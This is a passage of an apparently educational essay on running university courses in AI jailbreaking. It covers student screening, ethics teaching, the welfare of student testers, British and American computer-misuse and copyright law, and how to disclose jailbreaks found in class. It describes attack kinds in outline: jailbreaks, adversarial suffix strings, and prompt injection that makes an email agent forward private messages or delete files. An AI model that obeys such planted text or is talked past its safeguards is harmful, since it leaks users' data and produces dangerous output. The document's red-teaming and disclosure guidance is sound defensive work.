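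Andy Farnell, who teaches cybersecurity at several European universities, worries more about what students do after they leave. In Times Higher Education, soon after Western countries imposed sanctions on Russia over Ukraine, he wondered whether some of the hackers expected to retaliate had been in his classes. Every semester a few students ask him how to hack a lover's phone, and others attend the classes on attack but never those on defence. Farnell writes that he knows there are future criminals and enemy cyber-warriors among his students, but not who they are.

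The students may not know either whether they will misuse what they learn. In Farnell's account, some will find out only after they graduate, fail to find legitimate work, perhaps face deportation, and learn that somebody else wants their skills. No entrance test could detect an intention that doesn't exist yet. Helping students find decent jobs might do more to prevent misuse, and it would also give them the contact with employers that Pike's professionals recommended.

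Farnell asks whether teachers should watch some nationalities more closely, and is uncomfortable with the idea. Britain had already tried something similar with Prevent, a programme that from 2011 enlisted universities against radicalisation. Critics saw parts of it as instructions to spy on students and profile them by ethnicity, and a court struck some of it down in 2019. The ACM's code lists nationality among the grounds for prejudicial discrimination. Nationality is a poor guide to intent, since nearly everyone from any country is honest. Farnell also distrusts some of the British and American companies that send students. He still thinks the teaching is worth the risk, provided it includes values such as privacy and tolerance of dissent.

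### Why screening works badly

Personality tests have trouble telling future defenders from future criminals, although they look fairer than selecting students by nationality. In *Dark Traits and Hacking Potential*, Gaia, Sanders and colleagues (2021) surveyed 439 management and computer science students at an American university. Students who scored higher on manipulativeness and lack of remorse were more interested in both legal and illegal hacking. The full set of traits, together with students' estimates of the chance of getting caught, explained 41 per cent of the variation in interest in legal hacking and 37 per cent in illegal hacking. A university that rejected the high scorers would therefore lose many of the people most attracted to defensive work.

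Gaia and colleagues advised caution about using such tests on job applicants, who have good reason to lie. The students in their study answered for a little extra credit, and their answers did not affect admission to a course.

Manne (2026), in *To hack or not to hack, that is the ethical question*, reports on a University at Buffalo survey of more than 500 undergraduates. Like the study five years earlier, it found that interest in legal hacking was strongly linked to interest in illegal hacking. Lawrence Sanders, a co-author of both studies, is now more enthusiastic about screening tests, calling them "essential". He warns of ethical fading, in which practice in permitted settings makes an action so routine that people stop noticing when it is wrong.

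That finding makes screening harder, because teachers can't tell the two groups apart by their enthusiasm for the subject. The survey measured interest rather than conduct, and because it was a single survey, it can't show whether anyone's ethics faded over time. It gives teachers a reason to keep reminding students of the limits, but it doesn't help them decide which students to admit.

Even a good test would reject mostly honest people. Suppose that one applicant in 200 means harm, as in the earlier illustration, and that a test catches 80 per cent of such people while wrongly rejecting 10 per cent of everyone else. For every 200 applicants, it would reject on average

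1 × 0.80 = 0.8 who mean harm, and 199 × 0.10 = 19.9 who don't,

or about 25 honest applicants for each dishonest one. Nothing in the Buffalo research suggests that a test this accurate exists.

### Four ways of controlling entry

When Abertay University in Scotland launched a degree in ethical hacking, it planned to work with the Home Office and Disclosure Scotland, which checks criminal records, to exclude applicants with a criminal past (The Register, *Hacking students will need background checks*, 2006). The course leader, Lachlan McKinnon, admitted that there was "no guarantee", and pointed out that Harold Shipman had qualified as a doctor before becoming a murderer. Abertay's *BSc with Honours in Ethical Hacking*, which describes the degree for 2026 entry, doesn't mention background checks, but it mainly covers modules and assessment, so the university may still carry them out.

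A criminal record check finds only people whom the police have caught. Gaia and colleagues cite one security expert's estimate that 10,000 people get away with a privacy violation for each one caught. Even if that guess is a hundred times too high, most offenders would pass the check.

| Entry method | What it can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Prerequisites | Whether students know enough to follow the work and see its dangers | They give no information about intent and exclude talented people from other subjects |
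| Interview | Why an applicant wants the course | A good liar passes, and interviewers may prefer people like themselves |
| Background check | Whether the applicant has a relevant criminal record | It misses undetected offenders and may exclude someone for a teenage mistake |
| Signed undertaking | That the student has seen the rules | A dishonest student will sign it too |

Prerequisites and a signed undertaking are the best choice for most courses. Prerequisites address much of Ramezanifarkhani's objection and apply equally to everyone. But they should be modest for a jailbreaking class, since one of the most successful early competitors in Gray Swan's Arena was a lawyer. An undertaking like the one Calgary's students signed gives the university clear grounds for discipline and shows honest students where the limits are.

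Interviews suit small courses in which students will handle something dangerous, because the teacher can also use them to explain the rules. Background checks are harder to justify unless students will work on a real organisation's systems. None of these methods would catch a student who changes after enrolling. Farnell describes students who skip the defence classes, and a teacher can address this by opening each attack exercise only to those who have completed the defensive work before it.

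### Whether ethics teaching changes behaviour

Showing people a code of ethics seems to have very little effect. McNamara and colleagues gave 63 students and 105 professional developers 11 short stories about dilemmas at work and asked what they would do. They told about half the participants to follow the ACM code and showed them a short version. They told the rest only that their imaginary employer had strong ethical standards. The two groups' answers did not differ significantly on any story, even after the researchers excluded students who had barely looked at the code.

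Knowing about a real scandal may help more. One story resembled the Volkswagen case, in which engineers wrote software to cheat emissions tests. None of the 19 students who recognised the case said they would write such software, compared with 12 of the other 44. The researchers didn't control who knew about Volkswagen, so those students may have been more interested in ethics or have known which answer looked bad. Even so, a teacher with a spare hour should probably spend it discussing the Singapore student who went to jail for changing grades rather than reading out the code of conduct.

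These decisions were imaginary, and reading a code for a few minutes is much less than taking a course. Harrington's research, cited by McNamara and colleagues, also used imaginary situations but dealt more directly with computer abuse, such as writing viruses or breaking into systems. Codes had little effect on employees' judgements and intentions, and a tendency to deny responsibility mattered more. This suggests teaching students to recognise their own excuses, such as "the model would have told anyone".

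Studies of longer ethics teaching have mostly used less demanding tests. *Embedded EthiCS* (2018) describes a Harvard programme that adds ethics to computing classes. The programme asked students for their opinions, and in every course more than 80 per cent agreed that the sessions were interesting. *The Effectiveness of Embedded Values Analysis Modules in Computer Science Education* (2022), from a similar programme at Northeastern University, acknowledges that the popularity of such teaching "has greatly surpassed careful assessment". The evidence for Hynninen's reflection questions is limited in the same way, because the only change that followed them was in what students wrote.

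Even the improvement in attitudes may not last. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues, 2026) reviews work by Horton and colleagues, who asked students about their interest in ethics and their confidence in handling ethical problems. Scores rose after one ethics module, fell between semesters, and rose back to the earlier level after another module. Several modules in the same semester had no more effect than one.

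Abdalla and colleagues then compared students' ethical views with their job applications. They asked 129 computing students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States which companies they had applied to and which uses of their work would trouble them. The researchers asked for an explanation when the answers conflicted, such as when someone who strongly objected to military work had applied to a company with military contracts. Most respondents ranked pay, location and workplace culture above ethical issues. Many justified the conflict by their need for money, with one willing to take "an internship from Satan" to avoid homelessness, or by the difficulty of finding a blameless employer.

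All their universities taught some AI ethics. The finding supports Farnell's worry that a graduate's principles may give way when work is scarce. It doesn't prove that the teaching failed, because the study had no comparison group without such teaching, and applying for a legal job is very different from committing a crime.

A jailbreaking course could measure students' conduct directly. In the baking exercise, the teacher could give an ethics lesson to half the pairs beforehand and to the other half afterwards, then compare how often each group asked the model for something outside the exercise. Students who know that the server keeps a log will behave better than they would at home, but the comparison would still be more informative than another questionnaire.

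### Protecting students from disturbing material

A student who jailbreaks a model may have to read the output, which could describe child abuse or encourage suicide in detail. Under ACM's code, leaders, including educators, should consider psychological well-being. There is little research on how testing AI affects people, so *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) draws on research on content moderators, who review disturbing posts for a living.

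In *AURA* (2024), an interview study of people who work with harmful content, participants described poor sleep, intrusive thoughts and constant watchfulness long after the exposure had ended. Red-teamers could also feel bad about themselves for causing the model to produce the material, especially if they were good at it. One found it easier to use a prepared list of prompts because they could think, "okay, I didn't come up with this".

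Students who spend an afternoon on jailbreaks should be at much less risk than people who do this every day, though a single answer could distress someone who has lived through what it describes. Some people enjoy the work, and feedback from paid participants in Anthropic's *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) was generally positive. The company had given them specific warnings about what they might see, suggested switching to less harmful tasks from time to time, and paid them for their time instead of setting quotas.

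A course can copy most of this. Marking students on their explanations serves the same purpose as not setting quotas, because students don't have to keep producing more harmful material to get a good grade. Teachers can also let students choose their subjects and take breaks. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) recommends giving red-teamers chances to talk openly about their mental health. Classes have little reason to use images, sound or video, which the paper warns may disturb people in new ways.

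The simplest way to protect students is to have them attack a model's refusals on a harmless topic, such as baking. If a course does need disturbing subjects, it should name them in a warning before students enrol, when they can still choose something else. Consent means less when the person asking for it also gives the marks, so the course should also offer an alternative task for the same credit, such as building a filter and testing it on harmless text. Students who choose the alternative shouldn't have to explain why, because the reason may be something that happened to them.

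## Law, permission to test and reporting of flaws

A class exercise is authorised if whoever controls the system has agreed to that kind of test. Several parties often share control. A university may own an application that runs on one company's model and another company's computers, and permission from one doesn't bind the others.

### Whose permission a class needs

If the university built the application, the person responsible for it has to give permission. That could be the teacher or the head of a department whose records the application can read. The permission should be short and in writing. It should list the students, the dates and the kinds of attack allowed, and include instructions for students who come across somebody's real data. Students who attack a university system without permission risk discipline, and prosecution if they read or damage other people's files.

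Bent owned the chatbot in *Hack Your Grade* but not the OpenAI model behind it, so OpenAI's terms also applied to the students' messages. OpenAI has little reason to object when students ask for undeserved A's. It would have much more reason to object to a request for bomb instructions sent through the same chatbot, and that request would come from the teacher's account.

Testing a commercial hosted model requires the provider's permission. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) reported in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that leading companies' terms prohibited independent testing for most of the sensitive flaws. Anthropic's usage policy of September 2025 forbade jailbreaking for harmful output without the company's prior authorisation. In its policy of December 2024, Google also forbade getting round its safety filters, but said it might make exceptions for educational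 or scientific reasons. That wording does not itself grant permission, and companies revise these policies often, so a teacher should get any exception in writing and check the versions in force when the course begins.

The most likely penalty is a closed account. Longpre and colleagues report that companies have suspended researchers without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal. Their co-author Reid Southen, a film artist, lost access to the image generator Midjourney after showing that it reproduced scenes from films. If a whole class shares one university account, one student's requests could lead the provider to cut off everyone, including people who use the model for unrelated research. The provider could also sue for breach of contract, though closing an account is much cheaper.

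Students don't need permission to run an open-weight model on their own computers, but the model's licence may set conditions. The MIT and Apache licences, which many developers use, don't restrict jailbreaking or retraining. Meta's use policy for Llama 3.2 forbids removing the model's safety measures. A student who breaks such a condition could lose the right to use the model and, in principle, face a copyright claim. Students who use rented or university computers also have to follow the rules of the rental company or the university.

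### Computer misuse law in the United States

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a federal crime to obtain information from a computer by intentionally accessing it without authorisation, or by exceeding one's authorisation. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court read the second part narrowly, holding that a person exceeds authorisation by entering a part of the computer that is off limits to them. The case concerned a police officer who had taken money to look up a number plate in a police database, against the rules. The Court found that he had not violated the Act, because he was entitled to use the database.

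On this reading, a student who talks a chatbot into a forbidden answer has probably misused a service rather than broken into one, though the Court left open whether a contract can put part of a system off limits. The case against the student is much stronger if they use prompt injection to read another customer's messages. If text they planted makes somebody's agent delete files, they may also have broken a separate rule against intentional damage. A student who opens a new account after the provider has closed the old one takes a bigger legal risk than they did with the original jailbreak, because the provider has plainly withdrawn its permission.

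Since 2022, the Justice Department has instructed federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. Its definition, which Longpre and colleagues quote, covers accessing a computer only to test for, investigate or fix a security flaw in good faith. The tester must also try to avoid harm and use the results mainly to improve security or safety.

This definition suits researchers better than a class. Students who practice a jailbreak that is already well known aren't obviously testing anything. It is also uncertain whether a model that writes something vile has a *security* flaw, and Longpre and colleagues had to widen the definition in their own proposal to include such cases. The instructions also don't bind state prosecutors or stop a company from suing.

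### Computer misuse law in Britain

Section 1 of Britain's *Computer Misuse Act 1990* makes it an offence to cause a computer to do something in order to get access to a program or data, if the person knows the access is unauthorised. The prosecution doesn't have to prove any damage. The maximum sentence is two years in prison. Under section 3, it is ten years for unauthorised acts by someone who intends to impair a computer or its data, or is reckless about whether the acts will do so.

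Access is unauthorised under the Act if the person neither controls "access of the kind in question" nor has consent from someone who does. This wording may make the British law stricter than the American one. A provider that allows ordinary conversation but forbids jailbreaking has arguably consented to one kind of access and refused another, and a student who has read the terms knows this. The student's lawyer could reply that a jailbreak uses the same model and text box, so it gives access to nothing the student couldn't already reach. It is unclear which argument would win. Prompt injection against a stranger's agent would be much easier to prosecute.

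Teachers have more reason to worry about section 3A, on tools. It covers three kinds of conduct:

- making, adapting or supplying an "article" while intending someone to use it for a computer misuse offence;
- supplying an article while believing that someone is likely to use it in that way;
- obtaining an article in order to use it for such an offence, or to supply it for one.

An article can be a program or any data in electronic form, so a saved prompt could count. The maximum sentence is again two years.

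A teacher who hands out an attack tool for coursework doesn't intend a crime, but the rule about belief poses more of a problem. In Trabelsi's logs, attacks on the campus network rose each time students practised them. A teacher who had read such logs and then gave the next class the same program to take home would find it harder to deny believing that misuse was likely. The prosecution would still have to prove what the teacher believed, and under Crown Prosecution Service guidance, prosecutors should consider whether a tool has legitimate uses. A teacher can largely avoid the problem by supplying attacks that work only on the class's own application.

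Britain has no special defence for security research, and the one the government plans would do little for students. In February 2026 the opposition proposed a clause that would have required ministers to review the need for such a defence, according to TheyWorkForYou's *New Clause 18* (2026). In May the government included reform of the Computer Misuse Act in its plans for a National Security Bill. The CyberUp Campaign, which had lobbied for the reform, told The Record, a cybersecurity news site, that this was "a genuine turning point".

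The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one*, which relies on unnamed people briefed on the proposals, describes a proposed legal defence that would cover only scanning internet-connected systems. Researchers would have to stop as soon as they found a weakness, without confirming that it was real. They would also have to be British nationals with a professional accreditation that only about 300 people hold, or 0.4 per cent of the country's skilled cybersecurity workers.

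A university class would fail nearly every condition. Few students hold an accreditation for experienced professionals, and many aren't British. The accredited person would have to do the test personally, so a qualified teacher couldn't have students do it. Scanning can't test a jailbreak, because the only way to find out whether it works is to try it. The Home Office said it was still refining the proposal.

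### American copyright law

Section 1201 of the US copyright statute forbids circumventing a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work, such as the encryption on a film. It also forbids supplying tools made for that purpose. At first sight this could cover jailbreaks, which bypass a technical measure of a sort.

The rule against breaking the protection on copyrighted works probably doesn't cover most jailbreaks. The software behind a hosted model may be copyrighted, but a jailbreak doesn't give the student access to that software. It makes the model generate new text, which may have no copyright owner. The rule is more likely to apply if students break the protection on a file of parameters, or get a model to reproduce a novel that its safeguards would otherwise block.

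Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions from section 1201. In the 2024 round, researchers asked for one covering tests of generative AI for bias and other harmful behaviour. The Librarian refused on the advice of the Copyright Office. The Office found that the obstacles the researchers described came from companies' terms and their control over accounts, which an exemption from copyright law would not have changed.

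An older exemption for good-faith security research remains in force until October 2027. It applies to software on a device the researcher has lawfully acquired, or on a system whose owner or operator has agreed to the research. A student testing a model on a laptop can therefore rely on it more easily than a student testing a company's service, who needs the company's agreement.

### Outputs that are illegal even in a test

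Permission from a model's owner can't make an illegal output legal. The British government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* confirms that creating, possessing or distributing images of child sexual abuse is already a crime, even when they are made with AI. A student who gets a model to produce such an image in a class exercise has committed the offence that the model's safeguard is meant to prevent.

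AI companies had the same problem. In November 2025, Lord Hanson, a Home Office minister, wrote that companies were "legally blocked" or faced "significant legal risk" when they tested whether models could produce such images, extreme pornography or intimate images of people who hadn't consented. Developers therefore couldn't tell when their safeguards had failed, he added (Hanson, 2025, *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*).

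Parliament's answer is in the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. Since 29 June 2026, the minister has had the power to make regulations that give authorised testers a defence. The list of offences that the defence may cover includes some that a student could commit with a text-only model:

| Output | Offence in England and Wales | On the list for the testing defence? |
|---|---|---|
| Indecent image of a child, including an AI-made one | Making or possessing it | Yes |
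| Written advice on sexually abusing children | Possessing it | Yes |
| Fake intimate image of an adult who hasn't consented | Creating it or asking for it | Yes |
| Extreme pornographic image | Possessing it | Yes |
| Information likely to be useful to a terrorist | Collecting or possessing it | No, but academic research can be a reasonable excuse |

The last row could cover bomb-making instructions, which people often request to test a jailbreak. A researcher has a fairly good excuse for having them, but a student who collected them for homework would have to argue that the homework counts as research.

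The Act provides a power to create a defence, but nobody can use that defence until the regulations exist and the minister has authorised that person. The authorisation may come with conditions, fees and fines. The Act defines the permitted activity as investigating what a technology can produce, so a class that set out to learn a technique might not qualify even if its university did. Universities should keep these subjects out of exercises.

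Altering an image model brings a further risk, because the Act makes it an offence to make, adapt or supply a generator of fake intimate images, with a maximum of three years in prison. This part came into force on the same day in June. The test is whether a reasonable person would think that someone had adapted the generator for that use. It is a defence to have taken all reasonable steps to prevent its use on people who haven't consented, but a student who removed an image model's safeguards and posted the result online would have trouble proving that. A similar offence for generators of child abuse images, with a maximum of five years, was not yet in force in August 2026. It will also cover possessing such a generator.

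American federal law also prohibits AI-made images that are indistinguishable from real child abuse, and an educational purpose is not a general defence. The law restricts text less. For example, teaching someone to make a bomb is a federal crime only if the teacher intends the knowledge to be used in a violent crime or knows that the student plans to use it that way.

### Proposals to protect good-faith testers

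In March 2024, Longpre and 22 colleagues, many of whom had tested AI models themselves, asked companies for two promises. The legal promise, or safe harbour, was that a company would not sue people who tested its models in good faith and followed its rules for reporting flaws. The technical promise was that it would not suspend their accounts. Testers need both, because a company that does not sue can still end a project by closing the tester's account.

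The proposal says that fear of suspension distorts research in several ways. Some researchers share findings only with close contacts, so others can't check them. Some study milder attacks than the ones they think are important. This second practice is a loss to research, but teachers should want it from beginners, who can learn the method on a harmless question, such as one about baking.

Companies can object that everyone misusing a model would claim to be a researcher if the claim were enough to keep an account open. Longpre and colleagues suggest that companies could let trusted universities or nonprofit organisations decide whose accounts to protect, or offer suspended researchers a proper appeal. An appeal is easier for a company to promise because the company doesn't have to trust anyone in advance. But it would be of little use to a class, since the term might be over before the company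 replied.

Having universities vouch for testers would suit a class better, but a university can't vouch for intentions it can't detect. It could instead vouch for the exercise by giving the provider a list of the accounts, the dates and the topics students will ask about. The provider could then ignore attempts that match the list and act on the rest.

Since 2024, companies have permitted more testing, mostly on narrow terms. Anthropic and OpenAI have paid selected outsiders to look for universal jailbreaks, and OpenAI required participants in its biology programme to sign confidentiality agreements. Google launched a rewards programme for AI flaws in October 2025 but excluded jailbreaks, which it asked people to report through the feedback button in its products. In January 2026 HackerOne, a company that runs such programmes for others, published a standard safe harbour for AI research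 that its customers can adopt. It protects testers only from companies that adopt it.

These arrangements are a real improvement for experienced researchers, but the companies still choose who can test, and a student can't rely on someone else's invitation. The companies' control over access was one of the original complaints. Longpre and colleagues describe a strong impression that knowing somebody at OpenAI made it easier to get into its access programmes.

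### Access for verified users

Companies also run schemes that give verified users fuller access to a model. OpenAI began one for security work, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026. Individuals verify their identity, or an organisation applies for its staff. The models then refuse fewer of their security questions, but the rules against malicious use still apply.

Verified access reduces the need for some jailbreaks. A defender who has it, for example, can get help analysing malware without tricking the model. But it only lets users ask the model more questions, so a teacher with verified access still needs separate permission to attack the model's safeguards before setting a jailbreaking exercise. Sharing the teacher's account with 40 students would also defeat the purpose of checking identities.

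At least one AI provider supports teaching about attacks on AI. In autumn 2026, the security company SpecterOps launched a training course in partnership with OpenAI. *Introducing Adversary Intelligence* (Schroeder, 2026) lists SpecterOps as a member of Trusted Access for Cyber. *SpecterOps & OpenAI launch AI security training course* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes eight hours of material with practical exercises, on subjects that include prompt injection, jailbreaks, weaknesses in the infrastructure around AI systems, and the use of AI in defence. Participants get 30 days with the course material and a separate 30 days with Codex, OpenAI's programming agent.

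A university could copy SpecterOps's arrangement with OpenAI more easily than its syllabus, which is aimed at people who already work in security. A provider that helps to plan a course can expect unusual requests and say in advance which systems participants may attack. But neither a partnership nor a place on the course gives anyone a general right to jailbreak OpenAI's products. A provider also has an interest in what the course teaches about its models, much as Barak's job at OpenAI was a possible conflict of interest for Harvard to disclose.

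### Reporting a jailbreak found in class

In coordinated disclosure, a researcher who finds a flaw privately tells someone who can fix it before making it public. Software researchers often give the company 90 days before they publish, but AI has no settled custom. Longpre and colleagues report that researchers disagreed about whether to warn a company before publishing and whether to publish the prompts they used, and that companies varied greatly in how likely they were to answer.

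Since students can't look up an accepted rule, the course has to set one before anyone finds a flaw. Suppose two students discover a jailbreak that works on a commercial model in week 10 of a 14-week course, during a test the provider has allowed. They should stop once they have made enough attempts to show that the success wasn't luck, and tell the teacher the same day. They shouldn't try it on other subjects to see how bad the answers can get, because the provider can do that itself with legal advice.

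The teacher then reports the jailbreak through the provider's channel for security or safety flaws. The report should give the exact prompt, the model's version, the settings, the dates, the number of attempts and how many succeeded. If the jailbreak worked through another company's application, the teacher should also report it to that company, which may be able to add a filter before the developer can retrain the model.

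The other students can hear what type of attack it was and that the teacher has reported it, but not the wording. The students who found the attack should keep the wording out of shared folders and the class chat. If the output might be an illegal image, nobody should copy it or attach it to the report, because sending it could be a further offence. The university's lawyers should take over at that point.

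A 90-day wait would end in week 23, nine weeks after the course ends, so the teacher has to mark the work while the flaw is still secret. The teacher can do this easily if students submit a report that explains the attack without giving its wording, plus a sealed appendix that only the markers read. Marks shouldn't depend on whether the provider confirms the flaw or pays a reward. Otherwise a slow reply could lower a student's grade, and students would have a reason to attack whichever company answers fastest.

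After the deadline, the students can usually publish the type of attack, the versions affected, the success rate and a demonstration on a harmless question. They should publish the full prompt only if the fix works and other researchers need the wording to check the result. Harvard, which puts student papers online, would need to add this check. Students should read the confidentiality terms of a company's rewards programme before joining, because by joining they may give up the right to publish at all.

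### Flaws that affect many models or have no repair

A jailbreak that works on one company's model may also work on its competitors' models, and a company that receives a report can fix only its own. In 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues used a program to find strings of odd characters that got past the refusals of open-weight models, and found that the strings also worked on leading commercial models. They warned OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before publishing. The companies could easily block the published strings, but the program could produce new ones.

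A class in this position could use an intermediary. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University passes reports of flaws to the companies concerned, and in April 2025 it published a notice about two jailbreaks that worked on services from several AI companies. An intermediary can set a single disclosure date for all the companies. Without a shared date, the first company to fix the flaw may reveal the method by announcing its fix while the others are still exposed. The students shouldn't test every model to find out which companies to notify, since each test needs its own permission.

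Students who find a flaw in an open-weight model should report it to the developer, even though existing copies will keep the flaw, and to the companies that run the model as a service, which can add filters. After that, waiting longer to publish protects few people. The students should ask how much their publication would add to what an attacker can already find. If many ways to make the same model comply are already online, one more adds little, and the paper may help people choose a safer model. If the attack is new and exposes dangerous knowledge in a capable model, its wording should stay private indefinitely, even though that makes the result harder for others to check.

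If David C is right, prompt injection may have no complete fix. Developers already know that their models sometimes obey planted text, but a report that a particular email agent forwards private messages when it reads such text gives the agent's owner a problem they can fix, by preventing the agent from sending messages without asking. After the owner does this, the students can publish what the agent was able to do and how the owner restricted it, which is the part other builders can use.
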